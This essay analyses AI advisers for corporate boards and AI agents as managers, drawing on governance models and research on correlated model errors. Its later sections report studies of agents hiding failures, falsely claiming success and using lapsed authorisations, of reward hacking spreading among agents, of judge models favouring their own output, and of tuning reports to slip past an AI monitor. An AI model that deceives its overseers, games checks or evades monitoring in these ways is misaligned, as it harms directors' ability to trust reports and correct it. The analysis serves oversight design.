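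The firm's test covers general knowledge, and an adviser that can read the relevant contract has less need to guess. Guessing is most dangerous when a record is missing, because a plausible invention could hide the gap that the directors most need to know about.

### The costs of knowing more

Even an accurate adviser could give directors more warnings than they can handle. Larcker and colleagues expect AI monitoring to produce many red flags, which boards would have to rank by importance.

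Suppose an adviser reads 100,000 transactions a quarter, of which 20 are real problems. It finds 16 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 500, so only about 3% of its warnings are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take the directors 86 hours. They could check only large sums, but agents can lose a lot of money by repeating a small error thousands of times, so the adviser would have to group related errors before applying a size threshold.

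Directors who ignore a warning that turns out to be important could face greater liability, because the adviser's reports leave a written record of the warning.

Fast analysis is also hard to stop. A board asks for one or two new scenarios when each takes a consultant three weeks, but it can always try another if each takes a minute. Larcker and colleagues warn of "analysis paralysis" and want stronger chairs who keep the discussion on decisions.

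They also reject software vendors' promise that AI will cut hours of preparation to seconds. Companies that gave directors much more information have reported that preparation took longer, because everyone expected directors to arrive better prepared. Checking the AI's output also takes time and requires directors to know the company's data well. An adviser could therefore widen access to information without easing the shortage of capacity, especially if the board treats its analysis as reading on top of the pack.

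Finally, Larcker and colleagues ask at what point directors with so much information almost become managers, and who would stop them from asking questions that go beyond oversight. The old rule of "noses in, fingers out" was easier to follow when directors saw little of daily operations. A director who can see every purchase order will find some that look foolish and will be tempted to intervene.

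Intervening is even easier when agents run the company, because directors could overrule an agent with one typed sentence, without the uncomfortable conversation that overruling a human executive involves. If the retailer's directors told its agents to cancel the $2 million stock order, the directors might well be right, but they would have made an operating decision themselves. At the next meeting, they would be judging its results as if management had made it.

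## How would management respond to a better-equipped board?

A manager who expects closer checks may misstate less, but may also tell the board less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this problem. In the model, the chief executive knows which projects the company could pursue, and the board can investigate those projects only once it knows what they are. A chief executive who shares this information gets better advice, but an informed board also tries harder to overrule the chief executive and impose a different project.

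The chief executive therefore weighs better advice against a greater risk of losing control. Independent directors are more willing to overrule the chief executive, who stops sharing information beyond some level of board independence. Shareholders may then do better with a "friendly" board, which learns more because it is reluctant to overrule.

This argument favors friendly boards only when the chief executive cares moderately about control, or when the board has almost no other way to learn what it needs. If the chief executive cares little about control, shareholders can have both a fully independent board and full disclosure. If the chief executive cares a great deal, the board may have to become so weak to get the information that shareholders prefer an independent board that knows less. A later model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), similarly predicts friendly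 boards where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage. Managers who run a company through thousands of automated decisions would have a very large information advantage.

A board-side adviser could make the board less dependent on the chief executive for information. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a board that often learns about projects by itself has less reason to be friendly to the chief executive in return for cooperation. Separating the board's jobs of advising and monitoring also helps. Adams and Ferreira show that a manager can speak freely to advisers who do not also monitor, and several European countries have a supervisory board separate from the management board.

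### A chief executive who can ask AI instead

Their model does not include AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a new model that does. Its players are the shareholders, the board (treated as one person) and the chief executive, and it runs for two periods.

Shareholders first choose the chief executive's bonus and how independent the board will be. Independence is the probability, π, that the board turns out to be willing to dismiss a weak chief executive. An unwilling board keeps the chief executive even when a better candidate is available. Ferreira and Li call π "monitoring intensity", but it measures willingness to dismiss, not how closely directors read the accounts.

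The chief executive then works to find a deal, such as an acquisition, assesses it and checks the assessment. If the assessment is right, the company profits and the chief executive earns the bonus. If it is wrong, the chief executive can ask the board for help. The directors know enough to solve any problem, but helping takes them away from compliance work, which sometimes destroys the deal's value.

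Asking for help also reveals that the chief executive was stuck. A chief executive who has failed on one deal has only a one-in-three chance of solving the next without AI, compared with one in two for a newcomer. A board that is willing to dismiss the chief executive will therefore do so.

In Ferreira and Li's numerical example, a correctly assessed deal is worth 1, taken here as $100 million. On that scale, the effort of finding a deal costs the chief executive the equivalent of $2 million, and having the job is worth $4.8 million a period on top of pay. The board's help succeeds 60% of the time. The best bonus works out to $4 million, so asking for help is worth 60% of that, or $2.4 million, to a chief executive who is stuck. That just offsets a 50% risk of losing the job, so shareholders set π at 0.50.

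AI changes this calculation because the chief executive can ask it for help instead of the board. Suppose AI can solve 20% of the problems the chief executive can't. The board can solve 60%, but consulting AI is private, so the board never learns that the chief executive was stuck. Going to the board now adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of success.

The bonus also falls, to about $3.3 million, because even a stuck chief executive now has some chance of earning it without the board, so a smaller bonus is enough to make finding deals worthwhile. Forty per cent of $3.3 million is $1.3 million, which makes up for only a 28% risk of dismissal. If shareholders want the chief executive to keep asking for help, they have to appoint a friendlier board.

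They do so in the model, and the chief executive keeps asking the board and never uses the AI's answer. Just having the AI available causes the company to keep weak chief executives more often and lose value. Chief executives gain nothing overall, because lower pay cancels out the benefit of a safer job.

AI can also make the chief executive better at assessing deals. This reduces π by lowering the bonus. A more capable chief executive earns the bonus more often, so shareholders can offer a smaller one, which gives the chief executive less reason to ask for help. The company still gains from the tool, because the extra successful deals and lower pay are worth more than the dismissals it forgoes.

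Real chief executives may have a further reason not to ask. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They became more confident and were right less often. A chief executive in that state of mind would be unaware of a problem rather than hiding it from the board.

### Giving the board AI too

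The obvious remedy is to improve the board's advice with AI as well. In the model, this multiplies the board's chance of solving a problem by a factor β. The best level of π is then:

π = (β(1 − η) − κ) · 2cα / (B(2α − 1 + κ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Probability that the board is willing to dismiss a weak chief executive | The result |
| η | Probability that taking up the board's time destroys the deal's value | 0.4 |
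| B | Value of the job to the chief executive in each period, apart from pay | 0.048 |
| c | Cost to the chief executive of the effort to find a deal | 0.02 |
| α | Factor by which AI raises the difficulty of the problems the chief executive can solve | 1 without AI |
| κ | Probability that AI alone solves a problem that the chief executive could not | 0 without AI |
| β | Factor by which AI raises the board's chance of solving a problem | 1 without AI |

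The first bracket is how much better the board is than AI as a source of help. Multiplying it by the bonus, 2cα/(2α − 1 + κ), gives what the chief executive gains by going to the board. Dividing that gain by B compares it with what the chief executive could lose.

| Case | Board's success rate | Bonus if a deal is worth $100 million | π from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | $4.0 million | 0.50 |
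| κ = 0.2, α = 1, β = 1 | 60% | $3.3 million | 0.28 |
| κ = 0.2, α = 1.5, β = 1 | 60% | $2.7 million | 0.23 |
| κ = 0.2, α = 1, β = 1.53 | 92% | $3.3 million | 0.50 |
| κ = 0.2, α = 1.5, β = 1.67 | 100% | $2.7 million | 0.45 |

The board's success rate would have to rise from 60% to 92% to bring π back to 0.50. If the chief executive also has a good tool (α = 1.5), even a board that solved every problem would raise π only to 0.45. Matching AI's progress isn't enough, because the bonus falls even if the board keeps the same lead. Ferreira and Li conclude that board AI can restore monitoring only if it helps directors considerably more than it helps chief executives.

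The formula holds only under three conditions. The board must be better than AI at solving problems (1 − η > κ), and the job must be worth at least twice the cost of effort (B ≥ 2c). M/B must also lie between 1 and (2α − η)/(1 − η − κ), where M = η(2/3 − 1/(2α)) is the expected gain from replacing a weak chief executive with a newcomer.

If M is smaller than B, shareholders would have to pay the chief executive more for bearing the risk of dismissal than they would gain from dismissals, so the best π is zero. If M/B is above the upper limit, replacement is so valuable that shareholders pay a larger bonus and set π at 1. In all three cases without board AI, M/B is between 1 and the upper limit. It is 1.39 in the first two cases, where the limits are 2.67 and 4, and 2.78 in the third, where the limit is 6.5.

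Ferreira and Li don't restate this last condition for a board with AI, and the last two rows of the table probably fail it. If the board's AI also helps in the second period, 1 − β(1 − η) replaces η in the condition. M then shrinks, because a weak chief executive with nearly perfect help does almost as well as a strong one. M falls below B once β passes about 1.19, or about 1.43 with the better tool. π is only 0.36 and 0.37 at those points, and the best π beyond them is zero. So in this example, no improvement in the board's advice would restore the original level of monitoring.

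That might not hurt shareholders, since a company depends much less on who runs it if its board can rescue nearly every deal. But it would disappoint anyone who wanted the AI to make the board tougher.

These numbers illustrate a theory that nobody has yet tested on real boards. The theory also predicts what happens when the chief executive uses AI and everything else stays constant, but companies are adopting AI everywhere at once. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because it depends only on the manager losing something by admitting a problem and having a private alternative.

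### Severance pay and faster checking

Shareholders in the model need a friendly board partly because the model limits severance pay. If the company could pay a dismissed chief executive the full $4.8 million the job was worth, the chief executive could ask for help without risk, and shareholders in the example could set π at 1.

Ferreira and Li point out that American tax law heavily penalises very large severance payments. They also show that a company might limit severance even without the tax penalty, because generous severance attracts unqualified people who expect to be hired, found out and paid to leave. AI could worsen this problem by making it easier to look like an expert. The company would then have to offer less severance and appoint a friendlier board.

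In the basic model, a chief executive who is stuck has no time to check the AI's answer, and so must choose between the AI and the board. If AI also makes checking faster, the chief executive can try the AI first and go to the board if the AI's answer is wrong. AI then no longer competes with the board's advice, and π in the example recovers from 0.28 to 0.42. This suggests that a board should welcome tools that help management verify its work more than tools that only produce answers.

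Even then, a weak chief executive whom the AI has rescued looks the same to the board as a strong one. In the example, a weak chief executive keeps the job 67% of the time, compared with 50% before AI.

### What if the board finds the problem itself?

A board-side adviser would spend much of its time finding facts that management hadn't mentioned. Ferreira and Li consider this separately from better advice. They suppose that with some probability, λ, the board discovers both the deal and whether the chief executive can assess it. In their model, raising λ doesn't make chief executives any more likely to come forward, even when the board will probably find out anyway.

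Let A be the chief executive's expected payoff from asking for help, and N the expected payoff from hiding the problem successfully. The board discovers a hidden problem with probability λ. It then helps with the deal, and the chief executive has the same chance of a bonus and the same risk of dismissal as if he or she had asked. Hiding is therefore worth λA + (1 − λ)N. For any λ below 1, asking is better than hiding whenever A is greater than N.

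The result depends on the assumption that chief executives fare no worse when the board catches them hiding something than when they volunteer it. Ferreira and Li defend this assumption by arguing that strategic problems are too complex and unpredictable to write into a contract. They accept that chief executives would be more forthcoming if concealment left verifiable evidence and their contracts penalized it.

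In a slightly changed version of their example, suppose the board's AI finds half of all hidden problems, and a chief executive caught hiding one loses the bonus. The adviser's discoveries would then matter. With κ at 0.2 and the bonus still at $3.3 million, a chief executive who was stuck would ask for help as long as π was below about 0.69, instead of 0.28. Shareholders would have to raise the bonus to make use of that higher threshold, because a greater risk of dismissal makes finding deals less attractive.

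The model also leaves little to discover, because its shareholders always design the job so that the chief executive discloses everything. In a company where management does withhold information, an adviser that uncovers that information is useful even if it doesn't change how management behaves.

### When the manager is an AI agent

Ferreira and Li assume that a chief executive's job consists of tasks that humans must perform, so in their model AI can assist but never replace the manager. That assumption, along with several others, doesn't hold when AI agents manage the company.

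The most important parameter is B, the value of the job to the manager. Shareholders need a friendly board in the model only because a manager who asks for help might lose a job he values. If an agent doesn't value keeping its job, B is zero, and the board loses no information by being ready to replace the agent. Taken literally, the model would then imply that shareholders should choose a fully independent board. An agent might still resist replacement if being replaced would stop it from carrying out its instructions, but a friendly board would be an odd remedy, since shareholders could change the instructions.

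The predictions about pay also fail, because an AI agent doesn't need a bonus to look for deals. One extension of the model is close to this case because it lets AI find deals without the chief executive's effort. Once AI is good enough, shareholders stop paying for effort, and both the bonus and π drop to zero. But the manager in that extension is still a human who wants to keep the job and now earns nothing by asking for help, so the result isn't a forecast for companies run by agents.

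The board's advice may also lose its value. If AI can solve more problems than the board can, the manager has no reason to ask the board for help. Shareholders then don't need to weaken oversight to encourage these requests, but the board loses what is, in the model, its main source of information about the manager. An agent that can assess acquisitions better than ten part-time directors won't reveal its weaknesses by asking them what to do. The board would have to find those weaknesses in other ways, such as through an adviser with access to the agent's logs.

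Logs also undermine the assumption behind the result on discovery. If they show that an agent identified a supplier's likely bankruptcy on 3 March and left it out of the April board pack, the board has written evidence that the agent withheld it. Directors can respond without a contract by having the agent's instructions changed or its permissions reduced. Fact-finding, which makes no difference in Ferreira and Li's model, may therefore be the most useful thing an adviser does when the managers are agents.

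People behind the agents may still have something to lose. A supplier paid to run the agents would lose its fees if the board replaced them, and a human executive who approves their largest decisions could lose a job. The original model may describe these people fairly well. It applies most directly to a company whose human chief executive consults AI, which is far more common today than management by agents.

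An agent that doesn't fear dismissal can still mislead the people it reports to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used AI agents on simple tasks, such as reading, writing and searching, with obstacles in the way. All 11 showed what the researchers call upward deception, which includes hiding failures and claiming to have done things they had not. Nobody had attacked the agents or encouraged them to deceive. A friendlier board would not prevent this, because ordinary obstacles triggered it.

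Pressure to report success can also lead to deception. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, describes three cases in which an agent behaved deceptively. In a coding task, the instructions demanded progress and warned the agent that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. In a security task, the agent recognised that it could not complete a required check, but the instructions urged it to report success. In the third case, the agent used an authorisation that was no longer valid to get a release registered, and did not disclose this.

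These cases are illustrative, so they don't show how often a company's agents would do the same. But as *DecepEval* points out, an agent can deceive in this way without inventing facts. An important omission from an accurate statement is very hard for directors to spot in a board pack.

A version of Adams and Ferreira's warning therefore applies even to agents that don't fear dismissal. If agents are penalized for reporting bad news honestly, the board may get less of it, and the penalty could be a lower score instead of a lost job. A board that wants candid agents would have to treat a loss they report much more leniently than one they conceal.

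### Agents chosen for the board's approval

That problem can arise even if nobody threatens an agent. Suppose a company tries several versions of its agents, each with different instructions, and keeps the one whose reports directors rate most highly, or a developer uses those ratings to train the next model. A version that puts a loss on page one may get a lower rating than a version that mentions it in a footnote. After several rounds, the company could have agents that are very good at satisfying directors, although none of them set out to.

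An adviser would help at first by exposing cruder attempts to conceal losses. But suppose a company is choosing among 100 versions of its AI manager, each of which has lost $1 million and hidden the loss in a different way. The adviser catches 95 of them. The other five have the best-looking reports, so the company keeps one of those. The adviser has detected 95% of the concealed losses but missed the one hidden by the agent that now runs the company.

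Real versions would differ in how much money they made, and an honest one with good results might be selected. But the example shows why the adviser's success rate on a random sample of reports could greatly overstate how well it would do in practice. The more closely a company selects its agents for reports that pass the adviser, the more it selects for whatever the adviser misses. Judging agents on outcomes they don't report themselves, such as the cash in the bank a year later, would weaken this effect, but it would be slower, and a company that changes its agents every month would be tempted not to wait.

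Models can learn to persuade an AI reader. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers used about 2,700 examples to train a small Llama model, rewarding it for changing the views of a larger one. Its gains in persuasiveness approached those of some larger models, though not the strongest. It also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models that were not used in the training. A board therefore can't assume that its adviser would be safe from agents trained to satisfy a different model, though there are other reasons why it matters whether both sides use the same model.

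The training also had a more reassuring effect. The models could become more persuasive by including more information and stating their confidence more accurately. If the adviser rewards complete and well-calibrated reports, agents that learn to meet its standards might write better ones. Problems arise when the adviser rates a misleading report just as highly.

### Rehearsing against the adviser

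Management can prepare for the board's AI without training any AI itself. Larcker and colleagues expect executives to test their presentations before the board sees them, by confidentially asking an AI for weaknesses and likely questions. They write that managers will "effectively have a real-time board member by their side". This could improve meetings, since executives could correct mistakes in a proposal before directors discuss it.

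Rehearsing a paper with a test reader can lead management to fix the business problem or only its description. The online retailer's agents, for example, counted a $0.3 million rebate before the company had earned it. If a test reader objected, the agents could remove the rebate from the margin, or they could call it "contracted supplier income" and keep rewording and retesting the paper until the objection disappeared.

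Management gains a considerable advantage if it tests many wordings of a paper before the board sees it. Suppose any one wording has a 10% chance of getting a misleading paper past the adviser. If management tries 20 wordings and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Similar wordings would tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. But the board sees only the final version, so its adviser gets one chance to object.

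Rehearsal works best against an adviser that reads only the board pack. New wording can't change the supplier's contract, so an adviser that reads the contract would still find that the retailer hasn't earned the rebate. Management would then have to influence the records, which is harder than rewriting a paragraph. Rehearsal is still useful for questions the records don't settle, such as whether a forecast is too optimistic or a new market is worth entering.

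When the adviser objects, management can also argue with it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how language models respond when a user disputes their answers. The models were less likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one, and rebuttals with fuller reasoning led to more corrections. But casual, confident disagreement persuaded models 84.5% of the time, and moved them away from right answers as well as wrong ones.

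The models tested included small ones such as GPT-4.1 Nano, and newer models may be less likely to give in to pressure. Still, a board could avoid much of the risk by keeping management out of the conversation. The researchers recommend presenting a disagreement as a new evaluation task in a fresh session. The adviser would then receive the underlying invoices and two documents to compare, its original finding and management's reply, with no user pressing it to change its answer.

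If agents manage the company, directors might also be able to see how management prepared what it tells the board. A human executive can test a speech on a private chatbot and delete the conversation, but an agent's drafts and test questions could stay in its log. An adviser with access to that log could tell the board that management had rewritten the paragraph on rebates 19 times, and show directors the first version.

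## What if both sides rely on the same model or provider?

Management's agents could best predict how the board's adviser would respond to a draft if both ran on the same AI model, because the agents could test every draft on another copy of that model first. But a shared model causes problems even when nobody tests drafts this way or tries to mislead the board. An agent may count a supplier's rebate too early, and an adviser with the same training may read the contract, make the same mistake and approve the figure.

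If the board and management use different models, the two models should be less likely to make the same mistakes, but they will still share some because AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Two different models can also come from the same provider, the company that trains a model and sells access to it, in which case the board and management depend on one supplier.

| What the two sides share | Example | Main failure |
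|---|---|---|
| The same model | Two copies of one model with different instructions | The adviser repeats management's mistakes or overrates work that resembles its own |
| Similar training | Models from two providers that learned from much the same text | The models make some of the same mistakes, though less often than two copies would |
| The same provider | Two models bought from one company | Both can stop working at once, and the provider profits from the agents its other product judges |

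A board may not know which of these applies to it. A software vendor can build an adviser on a model it rents from a provider, so an adviser sold under the vendor's own brand could be running on the same model that manages the company.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose management gets 10% of its decisions wrong (p), and the adviser, which judges every decision, misjudges 20% of them (q). If these errors are independent, the adviser misses 20% of management's mistakes, so 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all decisions are wrong and pass unnoticed. If they are correlated, the share is:

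pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The square root is 0.12 in this example, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 6 percentage points and brings the total to 8%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong decisions that pass unnoticed, as a share of all decisions | Share of management's mistakes that the adviser misses | Good decisions that the adviser objects to, as a share of all decisions |
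|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The adviser misjudges 20% of decisions in every row. But at a correlation of 0.5 it misses eight of every ten of management's mistakes, and at 0.67, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, it misses all of them.

The more closely an adviser's errors correlate with management's, the less often it objects to good decisions. A board comparing two products might therefore prefer the one that shares management's blind spots.

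### An AI chief executive and an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic and Andon Labs have already put one copy of a model in charge of another, in a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of this experiment. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran the shop and lost money, partly by handing out discounts and free items. The companies then gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to Cash in a chat channel.

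Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also moved the shop to newer models, given Claudius better tools and required it to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, and thinks the chief executive may have held the shop back.

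Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue as the discounts had. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, neither agent objected, and Cash called the idea brilliant. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

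Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots, and that this made sense because both ran on the same model. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't include a chief executive running on a different model. Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from training them to be helpful. Other providers train for helpfulness too, so a rival's model might also have approved the onion contract.

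### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Controlled experiments give better evidence that copies of a model miss each other's mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put questions about medical images to six small models. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that were easy to accept, the researchers found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

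An adviser that uses the same model as management may repeat management's errors even if it works out its own answer without seeing management's. When Jin and colleagues tested this approach on answers known to be wrong, the model produced the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. A narrower check worked better, in which the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

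A board could use the same method on the online retailer's accounts. It could ask its adviser whether the retailer had bought the extra $2 million of stock by the end of September, rather than whether a 30% margin is correct. The adviser could check the purchase against invoice dates, so it would be less likely to repeat management's reasoning.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output like its own, above equally good work from elsewhere. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked for it in judgments that should not depend on taste. Twelve models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and the researchers knew the right answers because they could run the tests.

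Most of the models were more likely to wrongly pass failing code if they had written it themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias. A few models showed no bias on this task. Some of the bias Pombal and colleagues measured may come from repeated mistakes, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code could easily misunderstand it again when checking.

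In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers rarely came first.

Some studies of self-preference are less careful. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies often confused bias with quality, because a strong model that prefers its own answer may be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a common pool, so that no model could favour its own writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. When the sets were labelled by source, the judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even if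 the label was false.

Self-preference may therefore do less harm when an adviser compares figures in a ledger than when it rates a written strategy paper. The board also loses nothing by not telling the adviser which model wrote the paper.

### When agents copy what the checker accepts

An adviser's verdicts can also change how management's agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no honest solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. The share rose to 94% when agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

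In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer that ran on the same model as the workers decided what to accept, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a model can reject cheating by its own copies when the rule is explicit and it can see the violation. But 59 of 172 workers still cheated after seeing the cheat in the team's record, where it was nearly always marked "rejected".

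So an adviser could correctly reject a bad accounting method and still help to spread it, if its findings go into a file that all of management's agents can read. Accepting a bad method would be worse, because agents that handle other suppliers might take approval of the retailer's unearned rebate as permission to count rebates early too. A later correction would help only partly. In the experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

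The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates could be very different in accounting. Models might also collude deliberately, which researchers have begun to study, but all the failures described here can happen without deliberate collusion.

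### How different are different models?

Changing the provider removes only part of the overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to the agreement in the first set and 7 in the second, so most of the overlap had other causes.

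More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this preference. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate.

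*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains why a different brand is weak evidence of independence. Providers train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes build them from a common base, and test them on the same benchmarks.

Models also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four older model families. On average, a judge gave answers from its own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, which seemed to account for more than half of the effect.

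Sensitivity to answer order was a larger flaw. The judge changed its verdict in 55% of comparisons when Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers. A board that asks its adviser to compare an original finding with management's reply should therefore run the comparison in both orders.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) provides the measurement closest to ρ. It recorded whether 17 models that work with images and text answered each question correctly. The correlation between models averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In the earlier example, the adviser would miss every mistake at a correlation of 0.67 and 84% of them at 0.53, so switching to another family would help only a little.

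But those models were all answering the same questions, and questions that are hard for all of them raise the correlation. An adviser that checks a sales figure against invoices does a different job from the agents that produced the figure, so its mistakes should overlap less with theirs.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to an adviser's job. The models had to decide whether a long research report or an AI agent's work log met a specific requirement, and human experts supplied the right answers for all 2,458 cases. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the logs.

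This is the best evidence that changing the provider helps. The models misjudged roughly 7% of the reports and 13% of the logs, so some overlap would have occurred by chance. A rough calculation that allows for this puts the correlation between 0.1 and 0.25, depending on how one counts overlap. In the earlier example, a correlation in that range would leave 3% to 5% of decisions wrong and unnoticed, compared with 8% at a correlation of 0.5.

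The three models also erred in different directions. On the agents' logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Claude was the strict one. A board therefore can't pick one strict model and rely on it for every kind of document.

### Cheaper ways to get a second opinion

A board might seek a second opinion from the same model by running it several times or giving it more sceptical instructions. Repetition removes random mistakes but not the ones the model makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote among repeated runs helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

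*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the instructions given to models hardly affected which tests their programs failed. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24% for five from the same model. Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, which is worrying for a board because unusual transactions are often the ones that most need a second opinion.

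Which models are paired matters more than how many providers are involved. Nogueira and colleagues found that some pairs of models failed together much less than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the model it was checking. The mistakes of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Before choosing an adviser, a board would have to measure how often each candidate fails on the same cases as management's agents.

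In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate the chances of 568 events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure doesn't belong in the formula above, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes, and an unlikely event will produce large errors in even two good forecasts. But all three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If management's agents are too confident that an acquisition will close by June, an adviser with the same bias could call the date realistic. The human forecasters in Spiro's data were much more accurate than any of the models, so a board might do better to ask people about its most important forecasts.

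### One provider with two clients

Even if their mistakes never coincided, two models from one provider could become unavailable on the same day if the provider went out of business or a government ordered it to withdraw its models. A company that used those models for both management and the board's adviser would have to do without both, or quickly replace them with models it hadn't tested in those roles.

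Ordinary outages are shorter but would do similar damage. If the agents stop halfway through paying suppliers, directors need to know at once which payments went out, and an adviser from the same provider may be offline too. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. That overlap would be longer if they rent computers from the same cloud company.

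Updates are harder to notice than outages. When a provider replaces a model with a new version, management and the adviser may both start behaving differently on the same day. The directors then have no unchanged system to compare against, and any test of the old adviser is out of date.

Confidentiality is a problem because the provider handles questions from two clients who may be in conflict. A director might ask the adviser how to replace the company's agents, or whether a finance executive has hidden a loss. If the board's adviser and management's agents share one company account, its administrator may be able to read these questions, even if the provider's staff do nothing wrong. A separate account that management does not run would prevent this, even with the same provider. Using a different provider would not help if management ran both accounts.

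The provider also has a financial interest in what the adviser finds. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from running the company's agents and $50,000 from the board's adviser. An adviser that persuades directors to switch to a competitor's agents would cost the provider 40 times what it brings in. Arthur Andersen faced the same conflict when it audited Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

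A provider's financial interest in both services is a reason for caution, not evidence that any provider has made its models go easy on its other products. A provider that did this would risk its reputation with every customer if anyone found out. But self-preference could favour the provider without anybody intending it, and the provider would have little financial reason to look for the bias. Contract terms can separate the two services to some extent, but the same provider is still paid for both.

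### The cost of choosing a different provider

The board could buy its adviser from another provider, but if management already uses the best model available, the board may have to accept a weaker one. The next table keeps management's error rate at 10% and assumes a correlation of 0.5 for the same model and 0.2 for a model from another provider, which is within the range suggested by Peng and colleagues' results.

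| Adviser | Decisions it misjudges | Wrong decisions that pass unnoticed | Good decisions it objects to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as management | 20% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Different and equally accurate | 20% | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| Different and weaker | 30% | 5.7% | 24.3% |
| Different and much weaker | 50% | 8.0% | 42.0% |

The weaker adviser that misjudges 30% of decisions still catches more of management's mistakes than the same-model adviser. It would have to misjudge half of all decisions before it missed as many. But it also objects to twice as many good decisions, so directors would spend much more time on false alarms and might start to ignore it. Kim and colleagues found this problem among AI judges, which underrated models more accurate than themselves because a judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the right answer.

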